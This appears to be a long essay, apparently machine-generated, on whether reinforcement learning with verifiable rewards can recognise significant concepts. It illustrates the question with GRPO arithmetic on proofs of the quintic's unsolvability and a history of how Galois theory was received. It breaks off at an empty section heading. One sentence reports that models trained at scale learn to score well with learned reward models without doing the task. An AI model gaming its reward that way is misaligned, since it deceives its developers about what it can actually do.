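# Can reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards recognise conceptual breakthroughs whose value takes decades to show?

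## What a verifiable reward measures, and the argument that it misses significance

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI language models on tasks whose results a computer program can check. The model tries a task several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the ones that passed. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and programming, where such programs (checkers) are easy to find. Some checkers compare a final answer with an answer key, and others run code against tests. For theorems, developers can use proof assistants such as Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step.

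Critics of the method grant that it makes models better at solving problems, but they argue that its reward carries no information about significance, meaning whether an idea will matter to later work. A program can quickly check that a proof is correct, but this check doesn't show whether an idea inside the proof will be significant. Some of the largest advances in mathematics and science were new concepts, meaning definitions or ways of framing problems, and people sometimes took decades to see their use. The critics' usual example is group theory, the mathematical study of symmetry, which grew out of work by Évariste Galois around 1830 and won acceptance only long after his death.

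### From attempts to an update

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for training language models. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, responses are scored by a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The Tulu developers replaced the reward model with a function that checked each response and returned 10 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. They used it on about 30,000 prompts, half of them school and competition mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with a constraint that code can test, such as a minimum word count. By April 2026, *The Past Is Not Past* called RLVR the dominant paradigm in reinforcement learning for language models, with checkers ranging from answer matchers to sandboxes for running generated programs.

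One round of training goes as follows.

1. The training program picks a task, for instance a theorem stated in Lean.
2. The current model writes several independent attempts.
3. The checker gives each attempt a reward, here 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. The training program compares the rewards within the group and computes a number for each attempt, the advantage.
5. It then adjusts the model so that the text of attempts with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less so.

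The most widely used rule for step 4 comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and goes by the name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). If r_i is the reward of attempt i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Earlier algorithms trained a second network, about as large as the first, to estimate how well the model could expect to do on a task. GRPO uses the group's average for that purpose and so saves the cost of the second network. Because of the division, it makes no difference whether a correct attempt gets 1 or 10. Two further terms restrain the update. One caps how far a single step can push the probability of a piece of text, and the other penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

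*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made this procedure famous. The developers drew 16 attempts per question and rewarded a correct final answer and the required format, but placed no constraint on the reasoning. They didn't use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because, in their experience, models trained at large scale find ways to score well with them without doing the task well. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, went through 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, so the checkers had to grade about 5.3 million attempts, which is only practical if each verdict is fast and uses little compute.

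### Four proofs of one theorem

Suppose a model must prove that the general quintic, an equation of degree five, has no formula in radicals. Such a formula would give the solutions in terms of the coefficients using only arithmetic and root extraction, as the quadratic formula does for degree two. The model makes four attempts. The first contains an error. The second proves the theorem directly in the existing language of algebra, much as Niels Henrik Abel did in the 1820s. The third is a long brute-force proof that checks a vast number of cases. The fourth introduces the concept of a group, a collection of symmetries that one can combine and undo, and derives the theorem from the structure of the equation's group.

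Lean rejects the first proof and accepts the rest, so the rewards are 0, 1, 1, 1. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is about 0.433. The wrong proof gets an advantage of (0 − 0.75)/0.433, or about −1.73, and each correct proof gets (1 − 0.75)/0.433, or about +0.58. Software that computes the standard deviation by dividing by three instead of four gives −1.5 and +0.5. Either way, the proof that opens up a new branch of mathematics gets the same advantage as the one that works through cases.

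If the first attempt had succeeded too, all four rewards would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero, including the group-theory proof's. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) points out that such a group gives the model no training signal apart from the penalty for drift. A model that proves the theorem every time therefore learns nothing from having once proved it through group theory. If only the fourth attempt, the group-theory proof, had succeeded, the rewards would be 0, 0, 0, 1. That proof would get an advantage of +1.73 because it was the only one that worked, and this is the most that any attempt in a group of four can get under a pass-or-fail reward.

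Within an attempt, the basic version of the rule gives every token (a word or fragment of a word) the advantage of the whole attempt, so the lines that define a group get the same credit as the routine algebra around them. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a finer version in which a trained network scores each step of the reasoning. That would assign credit more precisely, but someone would still have to supply a network that rates how promising a definition is.

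Correct proofs that receive equal advantages are not always reinforced equally in practice. Andre He and colleagues trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO on 9,600 problems, using Lean as the checker and 32 attempts per problem. For the first 800 problems, they ranked the attempts on each by how probable the original model had made them, and looked at which correct proofs had become more probable by the end of training. The likeliest correct proofs usually had, but the rarest almost never had, even though nothing in the formula favours common proofs. The team attributed the bias to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model. A proof that uses a new concept is almost certainly one the model seldom writes, so plain GRPO may treat it worse than the worked example suggests.

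Researchers have responded with rules that favour rare solutions. He and colleagues cut the reward for correct attempts by up to a quarter, with the largest cut for the most likely attempt. This reversed the bias towards likely solutions, and their best variant solved 8,065 of the training problems, compared with 7,860 for ordinary GRPO. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, use strategies instead of probabilities. A larger language model groups all the attempts on a problem by their main idea, so that two uses of the quadratic formula count as one strategy and factoring as another. Training then multiplies each attempt's advantage by a weight, which at full strength is one divided by the number of attempts that share its strategy. *ExTra* (2026) adds a bonus for novelty relative to earlier responses, but only for correct attempts.

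In the quintic example, the strategy rule changes nothing if the sorting model finds four different strategies, because each then has a weight of one. If it groups the direct proof and the brute-force proof as one strategy, their advantages halve. The table shows that case next to the standard rule. It also shows the probability-based rule, assuming the attempts are listed from most to least likely.

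| Attempt | Reward | Standard advantage | Rule of He and colleagues | Rule of Hu and colleagues, two proofs grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proof | 0 | −1.73 | −1.72 | −1.73 |
| Direct proof | 1 | +0.58 | +0.41 | +0.29 |
| Brute-force proof | 1 | +0.58 | +0.57 | +0.29 |
| Proof introducing groups | 1 | +0.58 | +0.74 | +0.58 |

Group theory now earns the higher reward because it is unusual, and a correct proof that took a pointless detour through an eccentric construction would score equally well. These rules keep a model from settling into a single habit, as their designers intended, but they don't address whether a proof is significant. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists a broader, technical version of that question among its unsolved problems, namely when a yes-or-no reward carries enough information for learning and when training needs something richer.

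### The argument and who has made it

Set out as premises, the critics' case is short.

1. Training needs a reward soon after each attempt.
2. What a checker can establish soon is correctness on a question that someone has already posed.
3. The significance of a concept depends on what people later do with it.
4. Therefore the reward cannot single out a significant concept from among the correct attempts.

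*RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, a Dwarkesh Podcast essay by the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, makes the fullest case that verifiable rewards miss significance. Patel argues that it can take decades or centuries to establish whether a scientific theory is right, and that the early evidence may point the wrong way. He is responding to the common inference that AI will do especially well at science because science is verifiable and AI is doing extremely well in verifiable domains. In 1543 Copernicus put the sun at the centre of the planets' motions, but his model predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's earth-centred one, which astronomers had been correcting for more than a thousand years. A checker that scored predictions would have given Ptolemy's model the higher score. In its favour, Copernicus's model explained why planets sometimes seem to move backwards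 and implied that Venus has phases like the moon's. But so did Tycho Brahe's rival model, in which the sun circles the earth and the planets circle the sun. The small yearly shift in the stars that would have distinguished the two was not measured until 1838.

Patel's other pair of cases is, if anything, harder for anyone designing a reward. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune almost exactly where he had calculated it would be. When Mercury strayed from its predicted path, astronomers reasoned the same way and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. A judge who had only the reasoning would have had to give both proposals the same mark. Patel also concludes that, since nobody can tell in advance which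 research programme will succeed, a population of AI scientists would need members who stick to unfashionable ideas for decades.

Patel applied the argument to mathematics in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* episode in June 2026. Abel had already proved that the quintic has no formula, so Galois added little towards solving that problem. The advantages of Galois's approach appeared in later mathematics, and later still in physics and cryptography. Patel said this "verification loop" took a hundred years. Sanderson, who makes the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, agreed that the case suits the argument and added that human judges had done no better at the time, because the academy rejected Galois's papers.

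The same conversation supports the first two premises better than the essay does. On the first, Patel observes that a task must be repeatable as well as quick to check. Checking whether an online purchase went through is trivial, yet AI systems have been slow to learn such chores, and he suspects this is because no shop will let a model practise the same checkout a thousand times in parallel. Training compares attempts that start from the same point, but a concept's reception in the world happens only once. On the second, Sanderson notes that a company can announce that its model has settled a famous conjecture, because everyone can see whether it has, whereas announcing that a model has thought of a very good conjecture would not impress people. Patel adds that there is no fundamental difference between a benchmark and a training environment, so whatever is hard to score in a benchmark is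 also hard to score in training. The reward that He and colleagues use, for example, depends only on a theorem statement and a candidate proof. It equals 1 when the proof establishes the statement, regardless of what mathematicians do next.

Systems that generate some of their own problems weaken the second premise slightly, because a person need not have posed the question. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind (2024) built for the International Mathematical Olympiad, kept training during the contest on its own variations of the contest problems, and each proof that Lean verified reinforced the model. But the reward was still for proving or disproving a statement, whoever wrote it, and not for asking a worthwhile question.

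The mathematician Terence Tao had supplied the third premise a few months earlier. In *Terence Tao* (March 2026), he told Patel that it is hard to assess whether an idea will be fruitful because "it depends on the future" and on culture, so reinforcement learning may never handle such judgements the way it handles more localised problems. Sceptics of reasoning models had already raised a similar doubt in online discussion. They said that a program can verify a proof, but asked what signal would show that a whole framework, such as category theory or the Bayesian account of probability, is useful in practice.

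Patel told Sanderson that there would probably be ways to train AI systems for conceptual work in the fairly near future, but he claims that these would have to differ from current RLVR.

### The optimistic reading of the same facts

The AI researcher Jason Wei starts from nearly the same observations and arrives at a much more cheerful place. Many tasks are far easier to verify than to solve, as anyone knows who has checked a finished sudoku. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

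- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes a few seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- solutions can be ranked by quality, and not only passed or failed.

A problem such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons meets all five criteria, and Wei expects solutions to all solvable problems of this kind within a few years. He reads the history of deep learning as showing that "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized". An AI system's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which Patel and Sanderson discussed, fits Wei's expectation well. The conjecture is an old one about how often the same distance can occur between points in the plane.

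The concept of a group in 1830 meets hardly any of the conditions. Experts did not agree that it was good, and checking its value took several generations. Wei would presumably agree, since he says that many scientific hypotheses are harder to verify than to invent. A new diet, for example, takes a moment to propose and years to test. His law also implies that training will be hard wherever verification is hard, which is very close to the critics' argument. Wei and the critics differ over how much of science and mathematics can be measured, and over whether work done in advance can make more of it measurable. Wei is hopeful that it can. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does the same for code. The evidence for the value of group theory, however, came from the mathematics of the following century, so it could not have been prepared in advance.

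The critics' conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone. It also requires that nothing measurable soon after a concept appears correlates closely enough with its later use. Engineers can judge a bridge's design before it is built, even though its lifespan depends on decades of traffic and weather, because they know which present measurements correlate with a long life. Patel asserts something like the missing premise when he writes that "ex ante it is almost impossible to determine" which research programmes will turn out well. But a few paragraphs earlier he concedes that scientists moved on from Brahe's model long before 1838, guided by a mixture of judgement and heuristics that nobody has managed to spell out. If their judgement was better than luck, something available at the time carried information about the future, and a reward might in principle use it, though how much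 information there was and how reliable it was are empirical questions.

### Recognising a concept and producing one

The word "cannot" in the conclusion covers two failures, one of recognition and one of production. A reward recognises a valuable concept if it is higher for an attempt that contains the concept than for an equally correct attempt that does not. Training produces a valuable concept if the model comes to write attempts that contain it. The critics' argument is about recognition, but their pessimism about AI scientists is mostly about production, so they need a separate argument to connect the two.

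One version of the quintic example already shows production without recognition. When the other three attempts failed, the group-theory proof was reinforced as strongly as possible, although the checker measured only correctness. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward depended on final answers and format. During training, the model began to check its own work, reconsider, and explore alternative approaches, while its accuracy on a mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward did not target these habits directly, but they spread because attempts that contained them ended in correct answers more often. This shows that a reward can strengthen something it does not measure, but it is weak evidence about new concepts. People had been writing down second thoughts and alternative approaches long before any model trained on their text, whereas the notion of a group was absent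 from the mathematics that Galois read.

Even a reward that judged significance perfectly could fail, because GRPO compares only the attempts the model makes. If none of them contains a significant idea, the reward cannot reinforce one. Suppose a model finds the group-theory proof once in 512 attempts on average. A batch of 16 will then include it about 3% of the time, and in the other 97% a better reward would not help the model learn it.

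People who accept some or all of the premises have three replies. The first is to find a proxy, something measurable now that correlates with later value, such as the "smallness of the concepts" in a proof, which Sanderson suggested rewarding in his conversation with Patel. The second is to keep rewarding correct solutions and rely on hard problems to produce concepts indirectly, since, as Patel remarked in that conversation, people seem to form general concepts because these help with complicated problems. The third is to speed up uptake, so that a century's worth of use takes much less time. Sanderson imagines a program that endlessly extends its own copy of Mathlib, the main library of machine-checked mathematics in Lean. Later proofs in such a library could use a new definition as soon as it was added.

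## How Galois theory came to be valued

Historians can date most of the steps by which Galois's idea won acceptance, and the 1831 report rejecting it survives in full. We can therefore test Patel's claim that the value of group theory took a hundred years to verify. At each step, we can ask how the work would have scored at the time if judged by a proof checker such as Lean, by an expert referee, or by citation count. The answers depend on what Galois proved and what others had proved before him, so the mathematics comes first.

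### Lagrange counts values

By the middle of the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians had formulas for equations of degree three and four, but nobody could find one for degree five. In 1770 and 1771, Joseph-Louis Lagrange used permutations, the ways of rearranging an equation's roots (its solutions), to explain why these formulas worked.

Call the roots of a quartic, an equation of degree four, a, b, c and d. There are 24 ways to permute them, yet the expression (a+b)(c+d) takes only three values:

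(a+b)(c+d), (a+c)(b+d) and (a+d)(b+c).

If the roots are 1, 2, 3 and 4, these values are 21, 24 and 25. Someone who has only the equation, x⁴ − 10x³ + 35x² − 50x + 24 = 0, can find the values without knowing the roots. Permuting the roots only reorders the three values, so the cubic equation with those values as its solutions stays the same, and one can compute its coefficients from those of the quartic. Here the cubic is y³ − 70y² + 1629y − 12600 = 0, and the formula for cubics gives 21, 24 and 25.

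The rest needs only quadratics. The four roots add up to 10, from the quartic's second coefficient, so a+b and c+d have sum 10 and product 21, which makes them 3 and 7. Similarly, a+c and b+d are 4 and 6, and a+d and b+c are both 5. Adding a+b = 3, a+c = 4 and a+d = 5 gives 12. This total is also 2a plus the sum of all four roots, so 2a + 10 = 12 and a = 1.

To repeat this for the quintic, one would want an expression in five variables that takes three or four values over the 120 permutations, because a cubic or a quartic would then determine it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sanderson asked for four values or fewer and suggested that this looks impossible. His condition is slightly too loose, since one value and two values are both possible. The sum a+b+c+d+e takes one value, but it is known from the start. The product of the ten differences between the roots, (a−b)(a−c) and so on up to (d−e),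 takes two, because a permutation can at most change its sign. It supplies only a single square root, which leaves the quintic unsolved.

An expression in five letters can't take exactly three or four values when the letters are permuted. Suppose it did, and consider a five-cycle, such as the permutation that sends a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e and e back to a. It shuffles the expression's values among themselves, and applying it five times puts everything back. Each value therefore first returns to its place after either one step or five, and a loop of five can't occur with only three or four values. So every five-cycle leaves the expression unchanged. Combining five-cycles produces all 60 even permutations, those that amount to an even number of swaps. These are half of the 120 permutations, so the expression takes at most two values, which contradicts the assumption that it takes three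 or four.

Lagrange's method turned the quintic into an equation of degree six, which was worse than the original. A checker that rewarded only a quintic formula would have given him nothing, and his account of the quartic explained how to solve an equation that people could already solve. Referees were no obstacle to a mathematician of his standing, but his work would have received few citations. Ehrhardt (2010), in *La naissance posthume d’Évariste Galois (1811-1832)*, attributes French mathematicians' loss of interest in the subject partly to Lagrange's relative failure. Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a paper in 1815 on how many values an expression can take, but it attracted little attention.

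### What Abel proved

Lagrange's count shows that one strategy fails, but a formula might work without using expressions of few values. Abel closed this gap in a proof that he printed himself in 1824 and published in fuller form in 1826. He showed that any formula in radicals for the quintic can be rewritten so that every radical in it is a rational expression in the roots, meaning one built by arithmetic from the roots and some fixed numbers. Permutations of the roots then act on the radicals too. The rest of the argument is easiest to follow in a shorter form, close to one that Pierre Wantzel published in 1845.

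1. Every permutation of the five roots leaves the equation's coefficients unchanged.
2. Let r be the first radical in the formula, for instance a cube root of some quantity R built from the coefficients. A permutation leaves R unchanged, so it can only turn r into another cube root of R. In other words, it multiplies r by some fixed number.
3. If the permutation is a five-cycle, doing it five times changes nothing, so the fifth power of its multiplier is 1.
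4. One can also build any five-cycle from two three-cycles, which move three roots round and leave two in place. Doing a three-cycle three times changes nothing, so the cube of the five-cycle's multiplier is 1 as well. Only the number 1 has both properties, and so five-cycles leave r unchanged. Three-cycles do too, because each is a combination of two five-cycles.
5. The next radical is a root of something built from the coefficients and r, all of which these cycles leave unchanged. The same reasoning applies to it, and to every later radical.
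6. The finished formula therefore stays the same under the three-cycle that sends a to b. But the formula is supposed to equal a, and the cycle turns a into b, which is a different root.

With four roots there are no five-cycles, so the argument has nothing to start from and the quartic keeps its formula.

Verifying Abel's proof is close to an ideal task for a checker. The question was centuries old, the answer is yes or no, and the proof was complete apart from minor slips that others repaired. August Leopold Crelle's new German journal published it in its first volume. Citations would have shown its value much later than a checker. According to Ehrhardt, Abel and Galois were the only people whose work on solving equations by radicals came before the Paris Academy of Sciences between 1800 and 1835, and the French journal that planned a translation of Abel's proof did not announce it until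 1842.

### The group of an equation

Abel's theorem rules out a single formula in radicals that solves every quintic. Some quintics can still be solved in radicals, but the theorem doesn't show which. Galois wanted a test that would decide this for any given equation. *The mathematical writings of Évariste Galois* (Neumann, 2011) contains the memoir in which he gave one, with an English translation on the facing pages.

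Galois's first proposition associates each equation with a set of permutations of its roots, which he called the group of the equation. One can calculate the value of an expression in the roots from the coefficients by arithmetic exactly when every permutation in the group leaves that value unchanged. For example, the equation x⁴ − 5x² + 6 = 0 has the roots a = √2, b = −√2, c = √3 and d = −√3. Since a + b is 0, which is a rational number, every permutation in the group must keep it 0. Swapping a with c would change it to √3 − √2, so that swap is not in the group. The group contains only four of the 24 permutations: leaving every root in place, swapping a with b, swapping c with d, and making both swaps.

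He then asked what happens to the group when one adds a new number to the known quantities, a step he called adjunction. If √2 becomes known in the example, a and b can no longer trade places and the group shrinks to two permutations. Solving an equation means shrinking its group until only the permutation that moves nothing is left. Galois showed that a root extraction of prime degree p can shrink the group only by splitting it into p equal parts, and only if all the parts contain the same rearrangements. Conversely, whenever such a split exists, some root extraction achieves it. An equation is therefore solvable by radicals exactly when such splits can reduce its group to a single permutation. For the general quartic, he traced the group's size from 24 to 12, 4, 2 and 1. These divisions by 2, 3, 2 and 2 correspond to the square root, cube root and two more square roots in the old formula.

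The test becomes concrete for equations of prime degree that don't factor. A quintic of this kind is solvable only if its roots can be numbered x₀ to x₄ so that each permutation in its group sends every x_k to x_(mk+n) for some fixed m and n, counting round from 4 back to 0. There are four choices of m and five of n, so the group contains at most 20 of the 120 possible permutations, and Galois wrote out all 20. He also gave an equivalent condition, that once any two roots are known, the others can be worked out from them by arithmetic.

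That condition quickly settles two examples. The roots of x⁵ − 2 = 0 are the fifth root of 2 multiplied by each of the five complex numbers whose fifth power is 1. Dividing one root by another gives one of those complex numbers, and its powers give the rest, so two roots determine all five and the equation is solvable. The equation x⁵ − 4x + 2 = 0, which also does not factor, has three real roots and two that are not real. Arithmetic on two real roots produces only real numbers, so it cannot produce the two that are not real. The equation is therefore not solvable, which Abel's theorem alone would not have shown.

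The documents indicate that Abel and Galois proved different theorems, rather than giving a routine and a visionary proof of the same one. Neumann finds nothing resembling a group in Abel's work. He also finds no place where Galois took the small step from his criterion to the unsolvability of the general quintic, and Sanderson notes that Galois never exhibited an unsolvable equation. A checker looking for a proof of Abel's theorem would have failed Galois's memoir because the theorem isn't in it. But Abel was moving towards Galois's question when he died. In November 1828 he wrote to Adrien-Marie Legendre that he had found a rule for deciding whether any given equation is solvable by radicals, and his posthumous notes state one half of a criterion much like Galois's for equations of prime degree.

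### Three submissions

Galois sent the Paris Academy his work on equations three times. Cauchy presented two papers for him in May and June 1829, when Galois was 17. Galois very probably withdrew them the following January, and the historian René Taton concluded that Cauchy had advised him to take account of what Abel had recently published. In February 1830 Galois entered a new version for the Academy's mathematics prize, and the Academy lost it. The prize went to Carl Jacobi and, posthumously, to Abel, for work on elliptic functions. The surviving memoir is Galois's third submission, from January 1831. Siméon-Denis Poisson and Sylvestre-François Lacroix examined it and on 4 July advised the Academy not to approve it.

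The referees complained mainly about the exposition. They wrote that they had tried hard to follow the proof, but that the reasoning was "neither clear enough nor well enough developed" for them to judge whether it was correct. The manuscript supports their complaint. Poisson pencilled beside one lemma that the proof was insufficient, although the result was true by a theorem of Lagrange's, and Neumann agrees with him. The next lemma originally had at most a single line of justification. Galois explained what a group is, and that combining two of its substitutions always gives a third, in a marginal note he added at the last minute, so the referees apparently read a memoir about groups that did not define them. Galois himself noted beside the proof of his second proposition that something was missing, and added, "I do not have the time."

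Lean would also have rejected the memoir, because its argument had missing steps. Both rejections concern completeness, so they are little evidence of whether a referee or a checker could have recognised the value of the idea in a finished version. A checker could have detected some of the memoir's value, since the criterion for prime degree answered a question that mathematicians already recognised. Poisson and Lacroix wrote that the theorem would belong entirely to Galois if he established it. With the gaps filled, it would have counted as a new theorem in 1831.

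The referees also judged the work's value, and their judgement looks poor today. They objected that the theorem, even if true, would hardly help anyone decide whether a given equation was solvable. They expected a condition that one could read off the coefficients or, at worst, test by solving equations of lower degree. They also took the theorem about prime degrees to be the point of the memoir, although Galois's preface presented it as one application of a general theory. The surviving text does describe a practical test, which is to form an auxiliary equation (of degree six for a quintic) and see whether it has a rational solution. But Ehrhardt (2011), in *Évariste Galois and the Social Time of Mathematics*, infers from the manuscripts that Galois made the applications more explicit after he had read the report.

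Neumann calls the report "a model of good refereeing", though later writers have often blamed Poisson. The mathematician Jacques Tits told the Academy in 1982 that he would have reached nearly the same opinion. Ehrhardt adds that getting a report at all was a good sign, since the Academy left many manuscripts unanswered. According to Ehrhardt, it also ignored or rejected the first submissions of Charles Sturm and Joseph Liouville, who both became leading mathematicians. The referees had invited Galois to publish the whole theory, because its parts might be easier to grasp together. He took offence and went back to politics. Ten days after the report, the police arrested him at a demonstration, and he spent most of his remaining months in prison.

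On 29 May 1832, the night before the duel that killed him, Galois summarised his discoveries in a letter to his friend Auguste Chevalier. He asked Chevalier to ask Jacobi or Carl Friedrich Gauss for a public opinion on the importance of the theorems, not their truth. Chevalier had the letter printed that September. Neumann knows of no reaction from Gauss or Jacobi, and of none from anyone else for a decade except a passing and rather negative remark in an 1835 edition of Lacroix's algebra textbook.

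### From Liouville to Jordan

A quarrel ended the silence about Galois's work. In August 1843 Liouville attacked the algebra of his rival Guglielmo Libri before the Academy, and Libri replied that Liouville was no authority on equations. On 4 September Liouville announced that he had found among Galois's papers an exact and profound solution to the problem of which equations of prime degree are solvable. Ehrhardt recounts that two weeks later Liouville used Galois's work against Libri. Libri had claimed to solve every equation whose roots are all rational expressions in one of them. Galois had remarked in his memoir that every equation depends on an auxiliary equation of that kind, so if Libri had been right, every equation would have been solvable. The first recorded use of Galois's theory by somebody else was therefore to refute a false claim, a use that is very easy to check.

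Liouville published the memoir in his journal in 1846. He added no proofs and never published the commentary he had promised. Apart from Galois's own late additions, this was the text the Academy had rejected, and Lean would have returned the same result for it in 1846 as at the time of the rejection. The readership, however, had changed. Ehrhardt finds no major result between 1832 and 1846 that would have created a new need for Galois's work, but permutations had entered the textbooks, equations were again a respectable subject, and the journal reached mathematicians all over Europe. Between 1844 and 1846 Cauchy also published a long series of notes on groups, which he called systems of conjugate substitutions. Neumann treats these notes and the 1846 edition as two more or less independent sources of group theory. They may not be fully independent, since Cauchy had handled Galois's first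 papers, but the group concept would probably have emerged even if Chevalier had lost the manuscripts.

Even mathematicians who tried to understand Galois's ideas were slow to do so. Joseph-Alfred Serret had heard Liouville lecture on Galois in the 1840s, but in his 1849 textbook he made clear that he had not yet understood the ideas. His 1866 edition gives a fairly full account. Part of the delay arose because Liouville had announced a commentary, and French mathematicians left the subject to him until the mid-1860s. Serret reportedly dropped pages on Galois from his second edition after Liouville protested. In Italy, Enrico Betti published attempts to fill the gaps in 1851 and 1852. In Britain, Arthur Cayley set out an abstract notion of a group in 1854 and cited Galois for the word in a footnote, although Neumann doubts that he understood Galois's ideas in any depth. In a citation count,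 Cayley's footnote and Betti's attempts to fill the gaps would have counted as the same kind of evidence.

Charles Hermite drew on another part of Galois's work, his statements about modular equations, which come from the theory of elliptic functions. In 1858 Hermite solved the general quintic with elliptic functions in place of radicals. *Charles Hermite's stroll through the Galois fields* (Goldstein) explains that Hermite fitted Galois's results into a large synthesis that is mostly missing from Galois theory today. Someone judging Galois's work in 1858 might well have named the statements about modular equations as the valuable part.

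In 1870 Camille Jordan published *Traité des substitutions et des équations algébriques*, a book of 667 large pages that he described as only a commentary on Galois. It provided what the referees had asked for in 1831, a developed theory with proofs that experts could follow, and it made groups the main subject. The historian B. Melvin Kiernan, quoted in Brunk's *The development of Galois theory*, says of Jordan's version that "these are theorems about groups", whose results apply to equations. By then, 39 years after Galois's submission, the theory would have satisfied a referee and been well cited, and it would have passed a proof checker if someone had patiently translated the proofs into formal language.

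### Whose theory it was

Historians disagree about how much of what Jordan and later authors valued was already in the memoir. Ehrhardt argues that Galois's successors remade it. Betti neglected adjunction, Serret added a practical side, Jordan moved away from equations, and in Germany Leopold Kronecker and Richard Dedekind stressed its most abstract parts. They seldom cited one another, and their versions differed. A common core emerged only with the textbooks of the 1890s, and it included ideas from Kronecker that were not in Galois's work. In her account, the text took more than a hundred years to acquire a settled meaning, and mathematicians then credited Galois with the entire theory and forgot those who had first reworked it.

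Neumann gives the memoir itself more credit. He writes that it created both group theory and Galois theory, and he considers its treatment of solvability simpler and more elegant than the one in modern textbooks. Harold Edwards went further and wrote a 1984 textbook of Galois theory that follows the memoir and includes a translation. The text supports Neumann and Edwards on at least one point. Galois defines adjunction among his opening principles and relies on it in most of his eight propositions, although Ehrhardt writes that the memoir barely mentions it. Her broader case holds up better, because nobody could have learned Galois theory as it stood in 1895 from the 1831 memoir.

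The contributions of the intermediaries are also disputed. Brunk holds that Cauchy, Betti and Serret had no lasting influence on Galois theory because they developed little that was original, and that Jordan first gave it a modern, abstract direction. Ehrhardt says that Serret's version stayed influential until the end of the century, largely because it appeared in a widely used textbook. Brunk also reports Kiernan's suggestion that Galois may have got the idea of a group from his schoolteacher, Louis-Paul-Émile Richard. Anyone assigning a reward in 1900 for the concept of a group would have had to divide it among at least half a dozen people, but if they had gone by citations, they would have given nearly all of it to Galois.

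### How long the loop was

Patel counts a hundred years from Galois's work to its uses in physics and cryptography. Other events could count as confirmation of its value, and the choice of event changes the delay by a factor of more than ten.

| Event that might count as confirmation | Date | Years after the 1831 submission |
|---|---|---|
| Liouville vouches for the main theorem | 1843 | 12 |
| Liouville publishes the memoir | 1846 | 15 |
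| Betti publishes a first reworking | 1851 | 20 |
| Jordan's treatise appears | 1870 | 39 |
| Crystallographers use groups to list the 230 symmetry types of crystals | 1891 | 60 |
| Several textbooks teach Galois theory | 1895 | 64 |
| Physicists find a particle that group theory had predicted | 1964 | 133 |
| The US government adopts a cipher built on a finite field | 2001 | 170 |

The textbook date marks a real change. In July 1898 an examination in Paris asked candidates to define the group of an equation and prove its fundamental property, which is Galois's first proposition. But acceptance was still uneven. A standard English textbook on the theory of equations, by William Burnside and Arthur Panton, appeared in repeated editions from 1881 to the 1920s without mentioning Galois or groups.

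The particle in the table is the omega-minus. In the early 1960s Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman independently arranged the known particles in patterns that come from a group called SU(3). One pattern had an empty place. Gell-Mann predicted the properties of the missing particle, and experimenters found it in 1964. That same year he and George Zweig proposed quarks to explain the patterns. The discovery is strong evidence that group theory is useful, but weaker evidence for the value of Galois's own work, because SU(3) is a continuous group, like the rotations of a sphere, and the theory of such groups goes back to Sophus Lie in the 1870s.

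Cryptography fits Patel's account less well. The cipher in the last row, the Advanced Encryption Standard, does its arithmetic in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements (here 256). Galois introduced such fields in a short paper on number theory in June 1830. *A History of Galois fields* (Brechenmacher, 2012) traces one line of their development from that paper through Jordan to a book by Leonard Dickson in 1901. An editor accepted Galois's paper immediately, yet the idea in it took longer than his others to be put to practical use, which suggests that early rejection and late usefulness are separate matters.

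The shorter delays in the table don't measure how long mathematicians needed to see the idea's value either. Galois died after the first 16 months, a friend kept the manuscripts for eleven years, and French mathematicians then waited for a commentary that never came. Neumann remarks that another young mathematician might have accepted the referees' criticism, rewritten the paper and become famous. If that is right, the concept could have had informed readers within a few years. That is still far too long for a training run, so the case does support the critics' point that the full worth of a concept shows only later.

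This history gives weaker support to the idea that nothing in the work pointed to its value beforehand. Liouville, working from Galois's own papers, praised the memoir before anyone had built on it. His verdict wasn't a neutral test, because he had a rival to defeat and was better prepared to read the memoir than anyone the Academy could have supplied in 1831. Still, most of his evidence was in the memoir itself, which gave a criterion that settled a known problem and a single explanation of why the quartic has a formula and where the method breaks down at degree five. An able judge could see those merits in the completed memoir without waiting for its applications in particle physics. But we can't tell from one famous success whether such a judge could also distinguish it from the many ingenious manuscripts that led nowhere.

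## How common long delays in recognition are

Twelve years passed before an expert vouched for Galois's theorem, and nearly forty before anyone published a full account of his theory. If such delays are typical for valuable ideas, early reactions are a poor basis for any reward. Galois was an unlucky exception if recognition usually takes only a few years, or if experts can often see an idea's value at once. The well-known cases from astronomy, chemistry and physics include longer delays than his, but also some very short ones. Bibliometricians, who study science through its publications and citations, have counted cases of late recognition across millions of papers.

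### Slow and fast verdicts

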